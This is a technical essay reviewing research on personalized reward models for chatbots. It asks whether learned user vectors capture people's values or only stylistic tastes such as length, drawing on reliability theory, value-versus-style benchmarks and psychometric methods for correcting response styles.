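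The weights a₁ to a_k describe how a person uses the cues, and b₁ to b_k describe how the cues relate to the truth. Someone who judges accuracy by length does well only if longer answers are more accurate. Karelaia and Hogarth combined results from 259 judgment tasks and found an average correlation of 0.55 between people's judgments and the truth. The predictions of the two equations correlated at 0.88 when people had two or three cues, but at 0.71 when they had more. A chatbot's answer has many more than three cues.

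PRISM has no data for a second equation, because nobody checked whether the answers were true or safe. But participants rated their preferred response on each of the seven attributes, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu used these ratings to see which cues went with which impressions. Participants tended to rate longer responses as more factual (a standardized association of 0.09) and responses with lists and headings as more helpful (0.07). The density of numbers and capitalized words, which the researchers used as a sign of factual content, had almost no association with perceived factuality (0.01). Phrases that urge caution also had almost no association with perceived safety (−0.01).

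These associations are all small, partly because participants rated only the response they liked best, and did so after the conversation had ended. They still suggest that counting the numbers in a text does not measure what participants mean by "factual".

### Three measures of the same attribute

A participant's stated priorities might therefore seem unrelated to her ratings simply because the researcher measured the attributes badly. To test this, Chen, Zheng and Zhu let the weight that participant i puts on attribute k depend on what she said in the survey:

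weight = β_k + γ_k S_ik

Here S_ik is the relative importance she gave the attribute, and β_k is the weight of someone who gave it average importance. If γ_k is zero, people who say they care about factuality reward it no more than anyone else does. If it is positive, their ratings agree with their words. The researchers estimated γ with three measures of each attribute:

- a text proxy, which is a single feature that a program can compute, such as the density of numbers for factuality;
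- a lens composite, which adds up twelve text features with weights that best predict how participants perceived the attribute;
- a profile of the chatbot that wrote the response, based on how strong other participants found that chatbot on the attribute.

They built the composites and profiles from half of the participants and tested them on the other half. The table shows γ in rating points, averaged over the seven attributes, with standard errors.

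| Measure of the attribute | γ with all three measures in one model | γ with each measure alone |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxies | 0.00 ± 0.09 | 0.08 ± 0.08 |
| Lens composites | 0.33 ± 0.14 | 0.42 ± 0.12 |
| Profiles from other participants | 0.85 ± 0.23 | 0.93 ± 0.23 |

The profiles show that people who say an attribute matters prefer chatbots that others consider strong on it. The text proxies show no relationship between people's stated priorities and what they reward. This difference between profiles and proxies is statistically significant (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple comparisons). The results for the composites fall in between, and the data cannot reliably separate them from either.

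The agreement between stated priorities and profiles is specific to the attribute that people named. The researchers tested this because the profiles might only measure how good a chatbot is overall. People who find a chatbot factual usually also find it helpful and well written, and the seven profiles correlate at 0.92 on average. The researchers paired each priority with the wrong profile, for example matching the importance of factuality with perceived creativity. Across six such mismatches, γ averaged −0.06 and never exceeded 0.28, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairing. When they removed overall quality from the profiles, γ fell to 0.29 but stayed clearly above zero.

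The profiles' advantage may still come from less noisy measurement rather than a better match to how people think. A profile averages many people's impressions, which cancels much of the noise, while the composites predicted new participants' impressions poorly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12. Each profile also describes a chatbot as a whole, so it can't show which features of a particular response earned its rating. Reward models score the text of individual responses, and the agreement was weakest at the level of individual responses.

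With profiles, γ was highest for helpfulness (1.50) and good writing (1.43), and lowest for reflecting the participant's values (0.17 ± 0.29). The low value is unsurprising because a religious and a secular participant may both want a chatbot to share their outlook but prefer different chatbots, so other people's average impression wouldn't predict either participant's preference.

The text proxy for this attribute is more personal, because it compares each response with the participant's own description of what matters to them. It showed no agreement either (0.02 ± 0.19). But it relies on embeddings, which capture shared subjects better than shared opinions. An answer that argues against religion can have an embedding close to that of a self-description that mentions faith. PRISM's ratings may therefore reflect participants' values in ways that neither measure could detect.

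### How well people know their own weights

The weak agreement could also mean that people don't know what drives their ratings, though experiments on other kinds of choice suggest that they often do. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or movies to watch, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Their reports correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments on homes, and at 0.57 for movies.

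About half the participants in the experiments on homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. With those participants excluded, the three correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Stated and fitted weights correlated less strongly for parents choosing between schools, at about 0.4 on average in two experiments in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*. In one of those experiments, 16 percent of choices would have been different if parents had applied the weights they stated.

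Morris and colleagues listed every option's attributes in their experiments, but a chatbot's answer has no label for its factuality or safety. People may know that they care about factuality and apply that standard consistently, yet judge it by cues they could not name.

### Length, which the survey left out

Response length, which the survey never mentioned, had the strongest association with ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that a one-standard-deviation increase in length went with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" went with 2.14 fewer points. They compared responses to the same message and adjusted for which chatbot wrote each one.

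After each conversation, participants wrote a few sentences of feedback, which the researchers searched for requests about length. At least 7 percent of participants asked for shorter answers at some point, and 24 percent for longer ones. The more a participant's requests in other conversations favored shorter answers, the lower their length weight was, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in the balance of requests. The link held when the researchers used only earlier conversations (0.68 points), so it does not depend on feedback that people wrote after the ratings in question.

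Relative priorities over the seven attributes added no detectable information about the length weight. A plain request about length is evidently a better guide to this taste than a ranking of general qualities. However, the search for length requests was crude and missed about four-fifths of those a human coder found, mostly indirect ones such as a wish for more examples.

Participants who gave a higher absolute rating to the importance of a chatbot reflecting their values rewarded length less, also by 0.78 points per standard deviation. Participants thought longer answers covered more viewpoints, so people who want a chatbot to share their outlook may care less for the extra text. If so, a length weight in a user vector would slightly reflect something other than style. But the researchers had not predicted this result, and it appeared in the raw slider positions, which partly depend on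 how a person uses sliders, but not in the relative priorities.

### Differences that exist but are hard to recover

Differences in how much people like long responses appear to be more than noise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu fitted a model that separates variation between people from variation between one person's conversations. After adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings, they estimated an average length weight of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about 9 percent of participants prefer shorter responses. Fradkin and colleagues found the same share among Arena's voters, who were judging newer chatbots that gave much longer answers.

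The evidence for these differences is strong. The test statistic for length was 103 in the real data, but never exceeded 5.7 in 100 simulated datasets with no stable differences between people. People also differed on refusals, coherence, informational density, and lists and headings.

A person's length weight varies just as much from one conversation to the next, again with a standard deviation of 0.17. Some of this variation is related to the subject. Length added 1.68 more points in conversations about controversial topics than in free conversation.

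People differ in how they weight the features, but each participant supplied far too little data to estimate a personal weight. The researchers split each participant's conversations at random into two halves, estimated the weights in each half, and correlated the two sets of estimates. The correlation averaged 0.021 over the twelve features and was 0.018 for length. Participants held a median of six conversations, so each half contained about three conversations and eleven responses. Simulations with real differences between people of the estimated size gave similarly low correlations, 0.044 for length and less for the other features.

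The reasons people gave for their choices were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between the two halves. After the researchers subtracted each person's average rating, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.54, so part of the consistency came from people's habits of giving high or low ratings.

An effect can be strong on average even when individual differences in it are hard to measure. *Reliability and statistical power* illustrates this with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. The mismatch makes the task harder in almost any group, but a person's score in one session often poorly predicts their score in another. Length in PRISM is similar. Its average effect is clear, but the weight estimated for each person is mostly noise.

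### The limit that reliability sets

A measurement that barely agrees with itself cannot agree closely with anything else. Reliability puts a number on this, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect repeatability. Each half in the split used only half of the data, so the Spearman–Brown formula converts the correlation r between halves into the reliability of the full set:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r) = (2 × 0.021) / 1.021 ≈ 0.041

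Charles Spearman's attenuation formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* explains, then connects the correlation that researchers observe with the one they would find if they could measure without error:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

*Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* points out that the square root of a score's reliability is the highest correlation the score can have with anything. A participant's weight on a feature has a reliability of 0.041. Even if its true correlation with a value such as honesty were 1, and a questionnaire measured honesty perfectly, the observed correlation would be only √0.041, or about 0.20.

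With more realistic numbers, such as a true correlation of 0.5 and a questionnaire reliability of 0.8, researchers will observe a correlation of only about 0.09. They might conclude that the weights are unrelated to values when the true relationship is fairly strong. A near-zero correlation between user vectors and a values questionnaire therefore means little unless the researchers also report how reliable the vectors are.

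Adding participants makes it easier to detect a link between people's stated priorities and what they reward. With about 950 people, a study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.09 at the usual 5 percent level. This is why it was detectable in PRISM that people who ask for shorter answers give length less weight, even though the dataset has too little data per person to estimate any individual's weight well. But a personalized assistant depends on the individual's vector, and adding participants does not make that vector more accurate.

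Collecting more data from each person would raise reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, participants would need about 23 times as many conversations, or about 140 each, to reach a reliability of 0.5, and about 560 each to reach 0.8. These estimates assume that tastes stay the same and that later conversations resemble the early ones. They also use an average over twelve features, several of which showed no detectable stable differences between people. For length alone, the simulated correlation of 0.044 implies a reliability of 0.08 and a ceiling of 0.29. A vector with a few well-chosen base functions, or one learned from hundreds of choices, might be more reliable, but its developers would have to measure that.

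Poor recovery also explains why personal information hardly helped Chen, Zheng and Zhu predict new choices. Their pooled model, which used no personal information, put 65.8 percent of response pairs in the right order. Adding each participant's own feature weights lowered this by 0.02 percentage points. The largest gain from personal information was 0.13 points, both from adding written feedback from a person's other conversations and from adding the person's taste for particular chatbots. Only the gain from feedback was distinguishable from zero. A more flexible pooled model, still without personal information, gained 1.11 points. This is consistent with PRISM-X, in which Kirk and colleagues found that personalized training did only slightly better than pooled training.

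### Stated tastes in fiction

People might find it easier to describe their taste in a field they know well. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 60 readers about how often and why they read, which genres they enjoy, and how much they care about qualities such as originality and rich characters. Each reader then saw 100 pairs of short passages and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The passages came from novels, poems, online stories and language models.

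The best model that used the survey answers correctly predicted 62 percent of new choices by readers in its training data and 63 percent of choices by readers outside it. A model trained only on one reader's choices correctly predicted 75.7 percent. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences are of limited use. They suggest that the survey may have missed what matters, that 60 readers may be too few to learn from, or that people's statements may contradict their choices.

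The 75.7 percent is probably too high. The researchers trained on 90 of a reader's choices, tested on the remaining ten after each of ten rounds of training, and kept the best score. Random guessing would average about 74 percent under this rule if the guesses were independent across rounds. Real training rounds resemble each other, which reduces the inflation, but it could still be large. A logistic regression fitted to each reader's own choices, without this selection, predicted about 62 percent of them correctly.

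The survey-based model's score of 62 or 63 percent is also hard to interpret, because it could come entirely from tastes that readers share. The model starts with weights common to all readers and adjusts them according to each reader's answers, but Chung and colleagues did not test the common weights alone. *LiteraryTaste* therefore gives no firm estimate of how much either source of information reveals about an individual. Stated preferences did no better in PRISM. *Drift* (2025) reports that GPT-4-turbo predicted about 57 percent of participants' choices when given their self-descriptions and stated preferences.

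### Short answers from older chatbots

PRISM's 50-word limit kept its 2023 chatbots' answers short. The median response that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analyzed was 57 words, and a technical limit cut off 13 percent of the responses mid-sentence. Someone with a high weight on length in these data prefers, say, 70 words to 40, but may still dislike an answer of a thousand words, so the weights may not apply to current assistants.

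Participants stated their priorities only once, so it is unclear how stable those priorities are. Nobody independently judged how accurate the responses were or whether refusals were appropriate. A participant who penalizes refusals may dislike the wording, or may object that the chatbot withheld something she had a right to know, and her ratings would look the same either way. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose an experiment in which researchers would vary attributes and concrete features across comparable prompts, and ask participants about both before showing them any responses.

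## What tests that vary values and style separately show

A user vector can record a preference only if the compared responses differ in the relevant way. Suppose user B, who cares only about tradition, always chooses between two secular answers. The answers in each pair don't differ in tradition, so B's weight of 2 never affects a choice, and B picks each answer half the time. With the usual penalty on large weights, a fitted model would give B weights near zero, as it would for someone with no preferences.

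### What PRISM and Community Alignment let people choose

Zhang and colleagues found that a language model's answers to the same prompt often vary little in the values they express. They collected answers from 21 models to 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel tips, and had GPT-4o judge which values the answers expressed. On average, only 15 percent of a model's sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values. When 15,000 people in five countries chose among answers to the same prompts, their preferences varied much more. The researchers estimate that the models' English answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

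The researchers then tested whether PRISM's responses could teach a model a value. GPT-4o replaced the participants and always picked the response that best expressed one value, such as tradition. Even with such consistent choices, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the original model only about half the time. The researchers then kept PRISM's prompts but had one model write four responses together, instructing it to make them "represent diverse values". Models fine-tuned on choices among these responses beat the original about 70 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o made the choices and judged the results in both conditions, so its biases are unlikely to explain the difference.

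PRISM's later turns probably offered even less variety than its opening ones, because participants were then comparing two responses from the same chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found that such responses were more alike in style and content than responses from different chatbots. The 50-word limit reduced differences in length but did not add differences in values, and longer responses still tended to get higher ratings.

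Community Alignment's opening sets contained three responses written together and a default response from Meta's Llama. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, writing four responses together raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent. At those rates, the median PRISM participant would see a traditional opening answer in about 1 of their 6 conversations, and the median Community Alignment participant would see one in about 16 of their 26. This comparison is rough, because PRISM's prompts were more often about values and Community Alignment had only three responses written together.

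Community Alignment varies values but doesn't hold style constant. Its survey of 15,000 people offered a default Llama answer alongside three that the researchers had edited to be balanced or to lean one way. Participants in the United States chose the default 61 percent of the time, and those in India 35 percent. The default usually expressed secular values or autonomy, but one of the edited answers did too, so many people may have chosen the default for its style or polish.

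Eldagla and colleagues found that the personal part of the vector didn't help in either PRISM or Community Alignment. In PRISM, personal values might leave no trace because the responses expressed such similar values. That explanation is much weaker for Community Alignment because of the difference between the datasets.

### Crossing four values with four styles

The *EVALUESTEER* benchmark varies values and style independently. It matches each of 24 PRISM questions with a statement from the World Values Survey. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two answers that leaned in opposite directions on the statement, then rewrote both at each end of four style scales: long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold.

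For any one question and style, this gives four answers, which form six pairs. In four of the pairs, the answers differ in values, and the correct choice is the one closer to the user's values. In the other two, they differ only in style, and the correct choice is the one in the user's preferred style. The number of test cases is

24 questions × 4 styles × 6 pairs × 288 user profiles = 165,888

There are therefore only 576 distinct pairs of answers, each tested with every profile. The profiles combine 18 sets of values with 16 sets of style preferences. Each set of values comes from a real survey respondent and covers four orientations, which are the opposite ends of Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions: traditional versus secular-rational, and survival versus self-expression.

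In one test case, the user's profile contains about 200 statements on subjects such as immigration, local crime and elections, including "God is not important in my life", along with a preference for long, sophisticated, tentative and warm answers. The question is "Should I believe in God?" Answer A presents belief as a personal choice and mentions relationships, hobbies and humanism as other sources of meaning. Answer B presents faith as a source of purpose, moral guidance and strength. The reward model must pick the answer this user would prefer, with instructions to put values before style. The correct choice is A. Both answers are long, so the user's preference for long answers doesn't favor either one. A conflict pair would pair the short version of A with the long version of B.

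The researchers tested four language models as judges and two reward models trained on preferences, all from 2025 or earlier. With the full profile, even the best was right less than 75 percent of the time, compared with over 99 percent when the profile contained only the relevant facts. The higher figure is partly due to the researchers keeping only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly from the relevant facts. The gap still shows that the models struggled to find those facts among the irrelevant ones.

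When values and style conflicted and the instructions did not say which came first, the models chose the preferred style about 66 percent of the time and the preferred value about 34 percent, a gap of 32.83 percentage points. All six models favored style. One possible reason was that a profile had about 200 statements about values and only four about style, which made the relevant value harder to find. But when the researchers repeated the test with four statements of each kind, including at least one about the relevant value, the models still favored style.

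This control equalizes the information about the user but not the size of the differences between answers. The long versions averaged 218 words and the short ones 49, a difference any model can detect. The difference in values can be subtle, as in the answers about God, where even the secular one is respectful of faith. The rewriting also changed more than style. GPT-4o was told to add examples and background to the long versions and to present arguments as established facts in the confident ones, and both instructions can change what an answer claims.

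Every profile in *EVALUESTEER* is text in the prompt, so its results show how reward models use written information about a person, not what a vector learned from that person's choices contains. The results still make the verdicts of language-model judges less trustworthy as evidence about values. For example, when Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on PRISM profiles, a language model decided which answers suited each person. If that judge, like the reward models, gave more weight to requests about style than to values, PReF could have won without capturing any values.

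### Pairs that differ in what one person asked for

Researchers can also try to keep style the same and vary only content, instead of varying both. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions that different people had asked about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question came with a list of points that the person asking wanted an answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to address those points and another to avoid them.

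Human raters gave the first kind of answer between 4.84 and 4.93 out of 5 for meeting the person's requirements, depending on the subject, and the second kind between 1.44 and 1.49. Both kinds scored well on general quality, but the answers that met the requirements averaged 4.89 to 4.97 for helpfulness, while the others averaged 4.30 to 4.55. A reward model could therefore do better than chance by picking the more helpful answer.

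Ma and colleagues ran three checks for stylistic shortcuts:

- **Shared words.** The two answers in a pair had similar wording, but the one that met the requirements shared 1.6 to 1.8 times as much vocabulary with the list.
- **Style-only classifiers.** A simple classifier that saw only how often each answer used 150 common words, such as "the" and "of", identified the right answer in 61 to 65 percent of pairs. Another used length, sentence length, punctuation and similar measures, and scored 62 to 65 percent.
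- **Paraphrases.** A language model reworded every answer while keeping its meaning. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

The paraphrase check is good evidence that the reward models did not depend on particular wording. It is weaker evidence about length, which a paraphrase can leave unchanged. The classifiers scored above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so style alone carries some information. The researchers trained the classifiers on pairs from the benchmark itself, so reward models trained elsewhere may not use the same cues. But a score in the low sixties on this benchmark is not enough to show that a model understands what a person wants.

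Gemini 3 Flash had the best result in the main test, 75.94 percent, without any information about the user. With the user's list, it scored about 98 to 99 percent. Much of what looks like a personal requirement can therefore be predicted without knowing the person. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a user with a work problem wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, which most people would consider sensible.

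The benchmark provides little evidence about learned user vectors because it has only one question per person. To test variational preference learning and PAL, the researchers had to replace each person's choices with text about that person. Variational preference learning then scored between 63 and 71 percent, and PAL between 52 and 57 percent. The requirements are also mostly topics an answer should cover. These concern content rather than style, but wanting advice about a supervisor is not a value in the sense of a goal held across situations.

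### What the parts of a reward model specialize in

Researchers can also examine what the components of a fitted model respond to. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, did this with mixture-of-experts reward models. Such a model has several scoring functions, called experts, and a router that weights them according to the prompt:

r(x, y) = π₁(x) r₁(x, y) + … + π_K(x) r_K(x, y)

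This resembles the weighted sum behind a user vector, except that the weights π depend on the prompt, not the person. The researchers compared ordinary training with a version they call sparse, which encourages the router to rely on few experts for each prompt, to use all the experts overall, and to keep the experts' scores from duplicating one another. They applied three tests.

The first test, coherence, checks whether the prompts that go to an expert have something in common. The researchers trained models with five experts on Reddit users' preferences. The questions fell into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction), but the training did not use these labels. The researchers then labeled each expert with a category and looked at the 50 test prompts that gave it the most weight. In the sparse model, 84.8 percent of these prompts belonged to the expert's category, compared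 with 60.8 percent under ordinary training.

The second test, correspondence, measures whether an expert is better at the prompts it receives. The sparse model's experts beat the average expert by 5.56 percentage points on their own categories, while ordinary experts did slightly worse than average. But overall accuracy fell from 72.9 to 70.2 percent.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the experts affect choices as expected by changing the routing weights directly. They used a dataset in which the better answer depends on the quality a user wants, such as clarity or creativity. During training, each prompt stated the desired quality. At test time, the researchers removed that statement and increased the weight of the expert most associated with the quality. When that expert received all the weight, the sparse model corrected more than 60 percent of the choices it had gotten wrong without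 this change, and few of its right choices became wrong. Increasing a randomly chosen expert's weight also changed many choices, but using the associated expert worked better.

The third test, composability, measures whether reweighting the same experts can represent a new preference. After the router learned from 50 examples, the sparse model's accuracy on seven such qualities rose by 25.81 points to 72.1 percent, while the ordinary model's rose by 9.57 points. On five simulated users from PersonalLLM, the sparse model gained 2.47 points and the ordinary one lost 0.74.

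These models recovered categories of topics and tasks, not styles or values. With 20 experts and a broader set of preferences, the sparse model's experts specialized in areas such as competition mathematics, code, summaries, personal advice and harmful requests. This is unsurprising, because the router receives only the prompt. It can distinguish a question about grief from one about algebra, but it has no information about whether the person asking is religious. The language model that described the experts was also given only prompts.

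The experiment with routing weights would still be useful for user vectors. Researchers could increase one weight in a user's vector and check whether the model favors more traditional answers, longer answers or both. Accuracy alone would not reveal this. On the broader data, the sparse model scored 83.8 percent and the ordinary model 84.8 percent, although only the sparse model had clearly specialized experts.

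### A crossed test for user vectors

A direct test would learn vectors from ordinary choices and then try them on pairs that separate values from style. It would have four steps:

1. Learn the base reward functions from many people's choices among responses that differ in both values and style.
2. Learn each new person's vector from that person's ordinary choices, and freeze it.
3. Write four answers to each of a set of new prompts: short and traditional, long and traditional, short and secular, and long and secular.
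4. Have the same people choose between pairs of these answers, and compare their choices with the predictions of their own vectors and of other people's.

Users A and B show why a test needs several kinds of pairs. A cares only about brevity and B only about tradition, but both had vectors near (1, 1) when the traditional answer was always the shorter one. The table gives the chance of picking the first answer in each pair, assuming the answers differ by one point on each quality that varies.

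| Pair | User A | User B | Prediction from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional or secular, equally long | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Short or long, equally traditional | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Long and traditional, or short and secular | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

If vectors capture values, a person's own vector should predict their choices better than another person's does when the answers are equally long. If vectors capture only a taste for length, that advantage should appear when the answers are equally traditional and disappear when they are equally long. If vectors contain little information about the individual, swapping one person's vector for another's should make no difference in either case. Writers may be unable to produce the four answers for some qualities, such as kindness after a death, which would support the view that style and values cannot be separated for those qualities.

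The test need not be large. On pairs where a person's own vector and another person's make opposite predictions, a vector with no personal information should be right half the time. About 780 such choices, or eight from each of 100 people, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an accuracy of 55 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. The test would need more choices if each person's choices resemble one another. Artificial users with known preferences, like those Eldagla and colleagues created, could first show whether the method can recover a value at all.

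No published study appears to have tested learned user vectors by varying values and style separately. Researchers usually measure accuracy on new response pairs from the same source. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, compares variational preference learning and several other methods this way on three benchmarks. *VISTA* (2026) learns a vector of 32 numbers meant to represent a person's values, but from survey answers instead of choices between responses.

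The closest existing test is *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which examines whether models generalize from a person's values or from shallow preferences. Each option combines a value with a surface feature. In a check of the materials, human participants learned which of two values a user preferred, then predicted which option the user would choose. They picked the option with the preferred value in 182 of 200 trials (91 percent). People can evidently recognize values in options written for the purpose, so it is possible to write suitable pairs. But these participants were told to look for the value, so the result doesn't show how much values would influence their own choices.

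## Removing response style statistically

Well-designed pairs separate values from style before anyone chooses. Most existing preference data comes from ordinary pairs, so researchers have to separate the two statistically afterward. Psychologists have methods for removing response styles from questionnaire data. The same methods can remove them from preference data, and the same algebra can remove a taste for length or formatting from a user vector. But the result can be badly wrong if researchers measure the taste poorly or if the taste comes from a value.

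### Habits in questionnaires and in preference data

Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas list eight response styles in *Response Styles in Survey Research*. Most research concerns four of them: agreeing with everything (acquiescence), disagreeing with everything, using the ends of the scale (extreme responding) and using the middle (midpoint responding). These habits can produce false findings. In one study the paper describes, women used both ends of a rating scale more than men did, and a familiar gender difference in passive leadership turned out to be spurious once the researcher accounted for this.

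Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown, in *Response biases*, add careless responding, which is answering without paying attention, and two habits of people who rate others. Lenient raters give everyone high marks. Raters prone to the halo effect like or dislike everything about whatever they are rating, including features they have not observed.

Most of these habits have a counterpart in preference data.

| Habit in a questionnaire | Counterpart in preference data | Effect on a user vector if ignored |
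|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with everything | Rating every response high | Little, once ratings become pairwise choices |
| Using the ends of the scale | Giving only very high or very low ratings | Weights too large, if the model uses the size of rating gaps |
| Using the middle | Declaring many ties | Weights too small |
| Disagreeing with everything | Rejecting both responses | Fewer usable choices |
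| Answering carelessly | Always picking the response on one side | Weights too small |

In Fradkin and colleagues' Arena data, the left response won 34 percent of votes and the right one 35 percent, while 17 percent were ties and 15 percent rejected both. Position evidently makes little difference on average, but the average would be the same if half the voters favored the left response and half the right.

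Suppose user B has a weight of 2 on tradition and also gives the right-hand answer a bonus of 2. When one answer is one point more traditional than the other, B picks it 98 percent of the time if it appears on the right, but only 50 percent of the time if it appears on the left, because the bonus then goes to the other answer. The average is 74 percent, so a model that ignores position would give B a weight of about 1 on tradition, half the true value. Since the position of each answer is recorded, developers can avoid this error by including a separate position term for each user.

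Pairwise choices already remove one response style, the habit of agreeing with everything. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012) point out in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* that people cannot do this when they have to choose between statements.

### Subtracting each person's average

Value surveys usually rely on ratings, so researchers must account for people who rate everything high. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) recommended a questionnaire for the European Social Survey that measures ten values with 21 short portraits of people. One describes a man who wants "a lot of money and expensive things". Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale.

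Some people find nearly every portrait similar to themselves. Schwartz therefore recommends correcting for each person's average rating. One way is to subtract it:

centered score = person's score on a value − person's mean rating over all 21 portraits

A person who scores 5 on tradition and averages 5 overall gets the same centered score as one who scores 3 and averages 3. Schwartz justifies centering by arguing that people act on tradeoffs between values, so a value's importance relative to the others is what matters. More commonly, researchers keep the original scores and enter the person's mean as a covariate, an extra variable that the analysis holds constant.

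Neither method changes how widely a person's ratings spread. Schwartz treats differences in that spread as real differences in how sharply people distinguish among their values. Dividing by the spread as well, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu did with the priorities in PRISM, magnifies errors in individual answers. It also leaves nothing to analyze when someone gives every item the same rating, as 33 of their participants did.

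Centering also forces scores to correlate negatively. If a person's k centered scores always add up to zero, the variance of their sum is zero. When all the scores have the same variance σ² and an average correlation r̄, this means that

kσ² + k(k − 1)r̄σ² = 0, so r̄ = −1/(k − 1)

After centering, the average correlation is −0.5 for three scores and −0.11 for ten, whatever people's values are. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.27 between the ten original scores in the European Social Survey. A negative correlation between two centered values is therefore weak evidence that people who care more about one care less about the other.

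The same algebra applies to LoRe, which requires each user's weights to add up to one. If LoRe has two base functions, their weights correlate at exactly −1 across users. If a developer found that users with a high weight on "tradition" had a low weight on "brevity", the constraint alone would explain the pattern.

### Measuring the habit with unrelated items

Centering removes a high average even when it reflects what a person cares about. Another approach is to measure response style with questions unrelated to the trait. Greenleaf (1992), in *Measuring Extreme Response Style*, developed such a measure of extreme responding using surveys of American consumers from 1975 and 1987. He recommends items that are uncorrelated with one another and that draw equal proportions of extreme answers. If all the questions were about religion, a devout person with moderate opinions on everything else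 would look like an extreme responder.

Researchers then predict the trait score from the style measures and keep the remainder:

corrected score = trait score − (a + b₁ × acquiescence + b₂ × extreme responding)

The constants a, b₁ and b₂ come from a linear regression across people. Wetzel and colleagues note that this assumes a straight-line relationship between the trait and the style, which may be false.

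Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, examined five response styles in representative samples from 11 European countries. They found that response styles can raise or lower the correlation between two scales, depending on how the styles themselves are correlated. In figures that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas quote from the study, correcting for response styles reduced the correlation between ethnocentrism and concern about health from 0.28 to 0.02. This looks right, because there was no obvious reason for those two attitudes to go together. But the correction also reduced the correlation between concern about health and concern about quality from 0.40 to 0.20. That correlation was plausible to begin with, so the correction may have removed part of a real relationship.

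Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas recommend at least five extra items for each style measure, and 10 to 14 when the style is the subject of the study. Measuring style from the trait questions avoids the extra items but can give a different result. In a comparison they cite, the two methods' scores for acquiescence correlated only weakly, although their scores for extreme responding agreed better.

For preference data, the equivalent of unrelated items would be pairs of nearly identical responses. A person's choices between them would show a habit of picking one side or declaring ties, because the responses differ so little.

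### Modeling the habit and the trait together

Item response models estimate a person's trait from the probability of each possible answer, and they can estimate a habit at the same time. Bolt and Johnson (2009), in *Addressing Score Bias and Differential Item Functioning*, take this approach to extreme responding. In a simple model of this type, the probability that a person gives rating c is proportional to

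exp(a_c θ + s_c η + b_c)

Here θ is the person's trait, η is their tendency to use the ends of the scale, and b_c is how popular the rating is overall. On a five-point scale, a_c could run from −2 to 2, while s_c is 1 for the two end ratings and 0 for the others. A high θ makes "strongly agree" more likely and "strongly disagree" less likely, whereas a high η makes both more likely.

If a questionnaire measures only one trait, a person who strongly agrees with every statement could have a high θ or a high η. Wetzel and colleagues explain that including items for several traits makes the two easier to separate. Someone who strongly agrees with the items for one trait and strongly disagrees with those for another is probably an extreme responder.

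Ulf Böckenholt's alternative, from 2012, divides each answer into a sequence of decisions. On a five-point scale, a person might first decide whether to take a side, then which side to take, and then whether to go to the end of the scale:

P(strongly agree) = P(takes a side) × P(agrees) × P(goes to the end)

The trait affects only the decision to agree or disagree, and the habits affect the other two decisions. The drawback, as Wetzel and colleagues point out, is that the model no longer uses the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree" to measure the trait.

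A similar tree would suit Arena. A voter would decide whether to reject both responses, then whether to declare a tie, and then which response to pick. Each user would have their own tendency to reject and to tie, and only the last decision would inform the user vector. Fradkin and colleagues instead count a tie as half a win for each response, so a voter who often ties looks nearly indifferent to everything. The tree avoids this but discards useful information. For example, when a person who hates tables rejects two responses full of them, the rejection reflects their taste, but the user vector would not learn from it.

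It is unclear how much these models improve on making no correction. Wetzel and colleagues know of no comprehensive comparison of the methods. In a simulation they cite, a model that did not correct for extreme responding recovered true trait levels about as well as models that did.

### Rating the same fictional people

Anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and colleagues introduced in 2004, adjust for differences in how people understand the same scale. Respondents rate themselves and several briefly described fictional people. With two vignettes, the researcher replaces the self-rating with its position relative to the vignette ratings: below both, equal to the lower, between them, equal to the higher, or above both. In King and colleagues' best-known example, Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed after the researchers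 adjusted the ratings using the vignettes.

The method assumes that everyone sees the same amount of the quality in each fictional person and applies the same standard to that person as to themselves. Daniel Bolt and colleagues later used vignettes to measure the style factor in an item response model. According to Wetzel and colleagues, this keeps the respondent's own trait from confounding the style measure.

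Having everyone rate a few standard responses would not reliably correct PRISM's sliders for response style, because a person who rates those responses higher than others do may really like them more, and a user vector should record that difference. Vignettes would suit questions such as "How formal is this response?" much better, because people can agree about formality even when they disagree about whether they like it.

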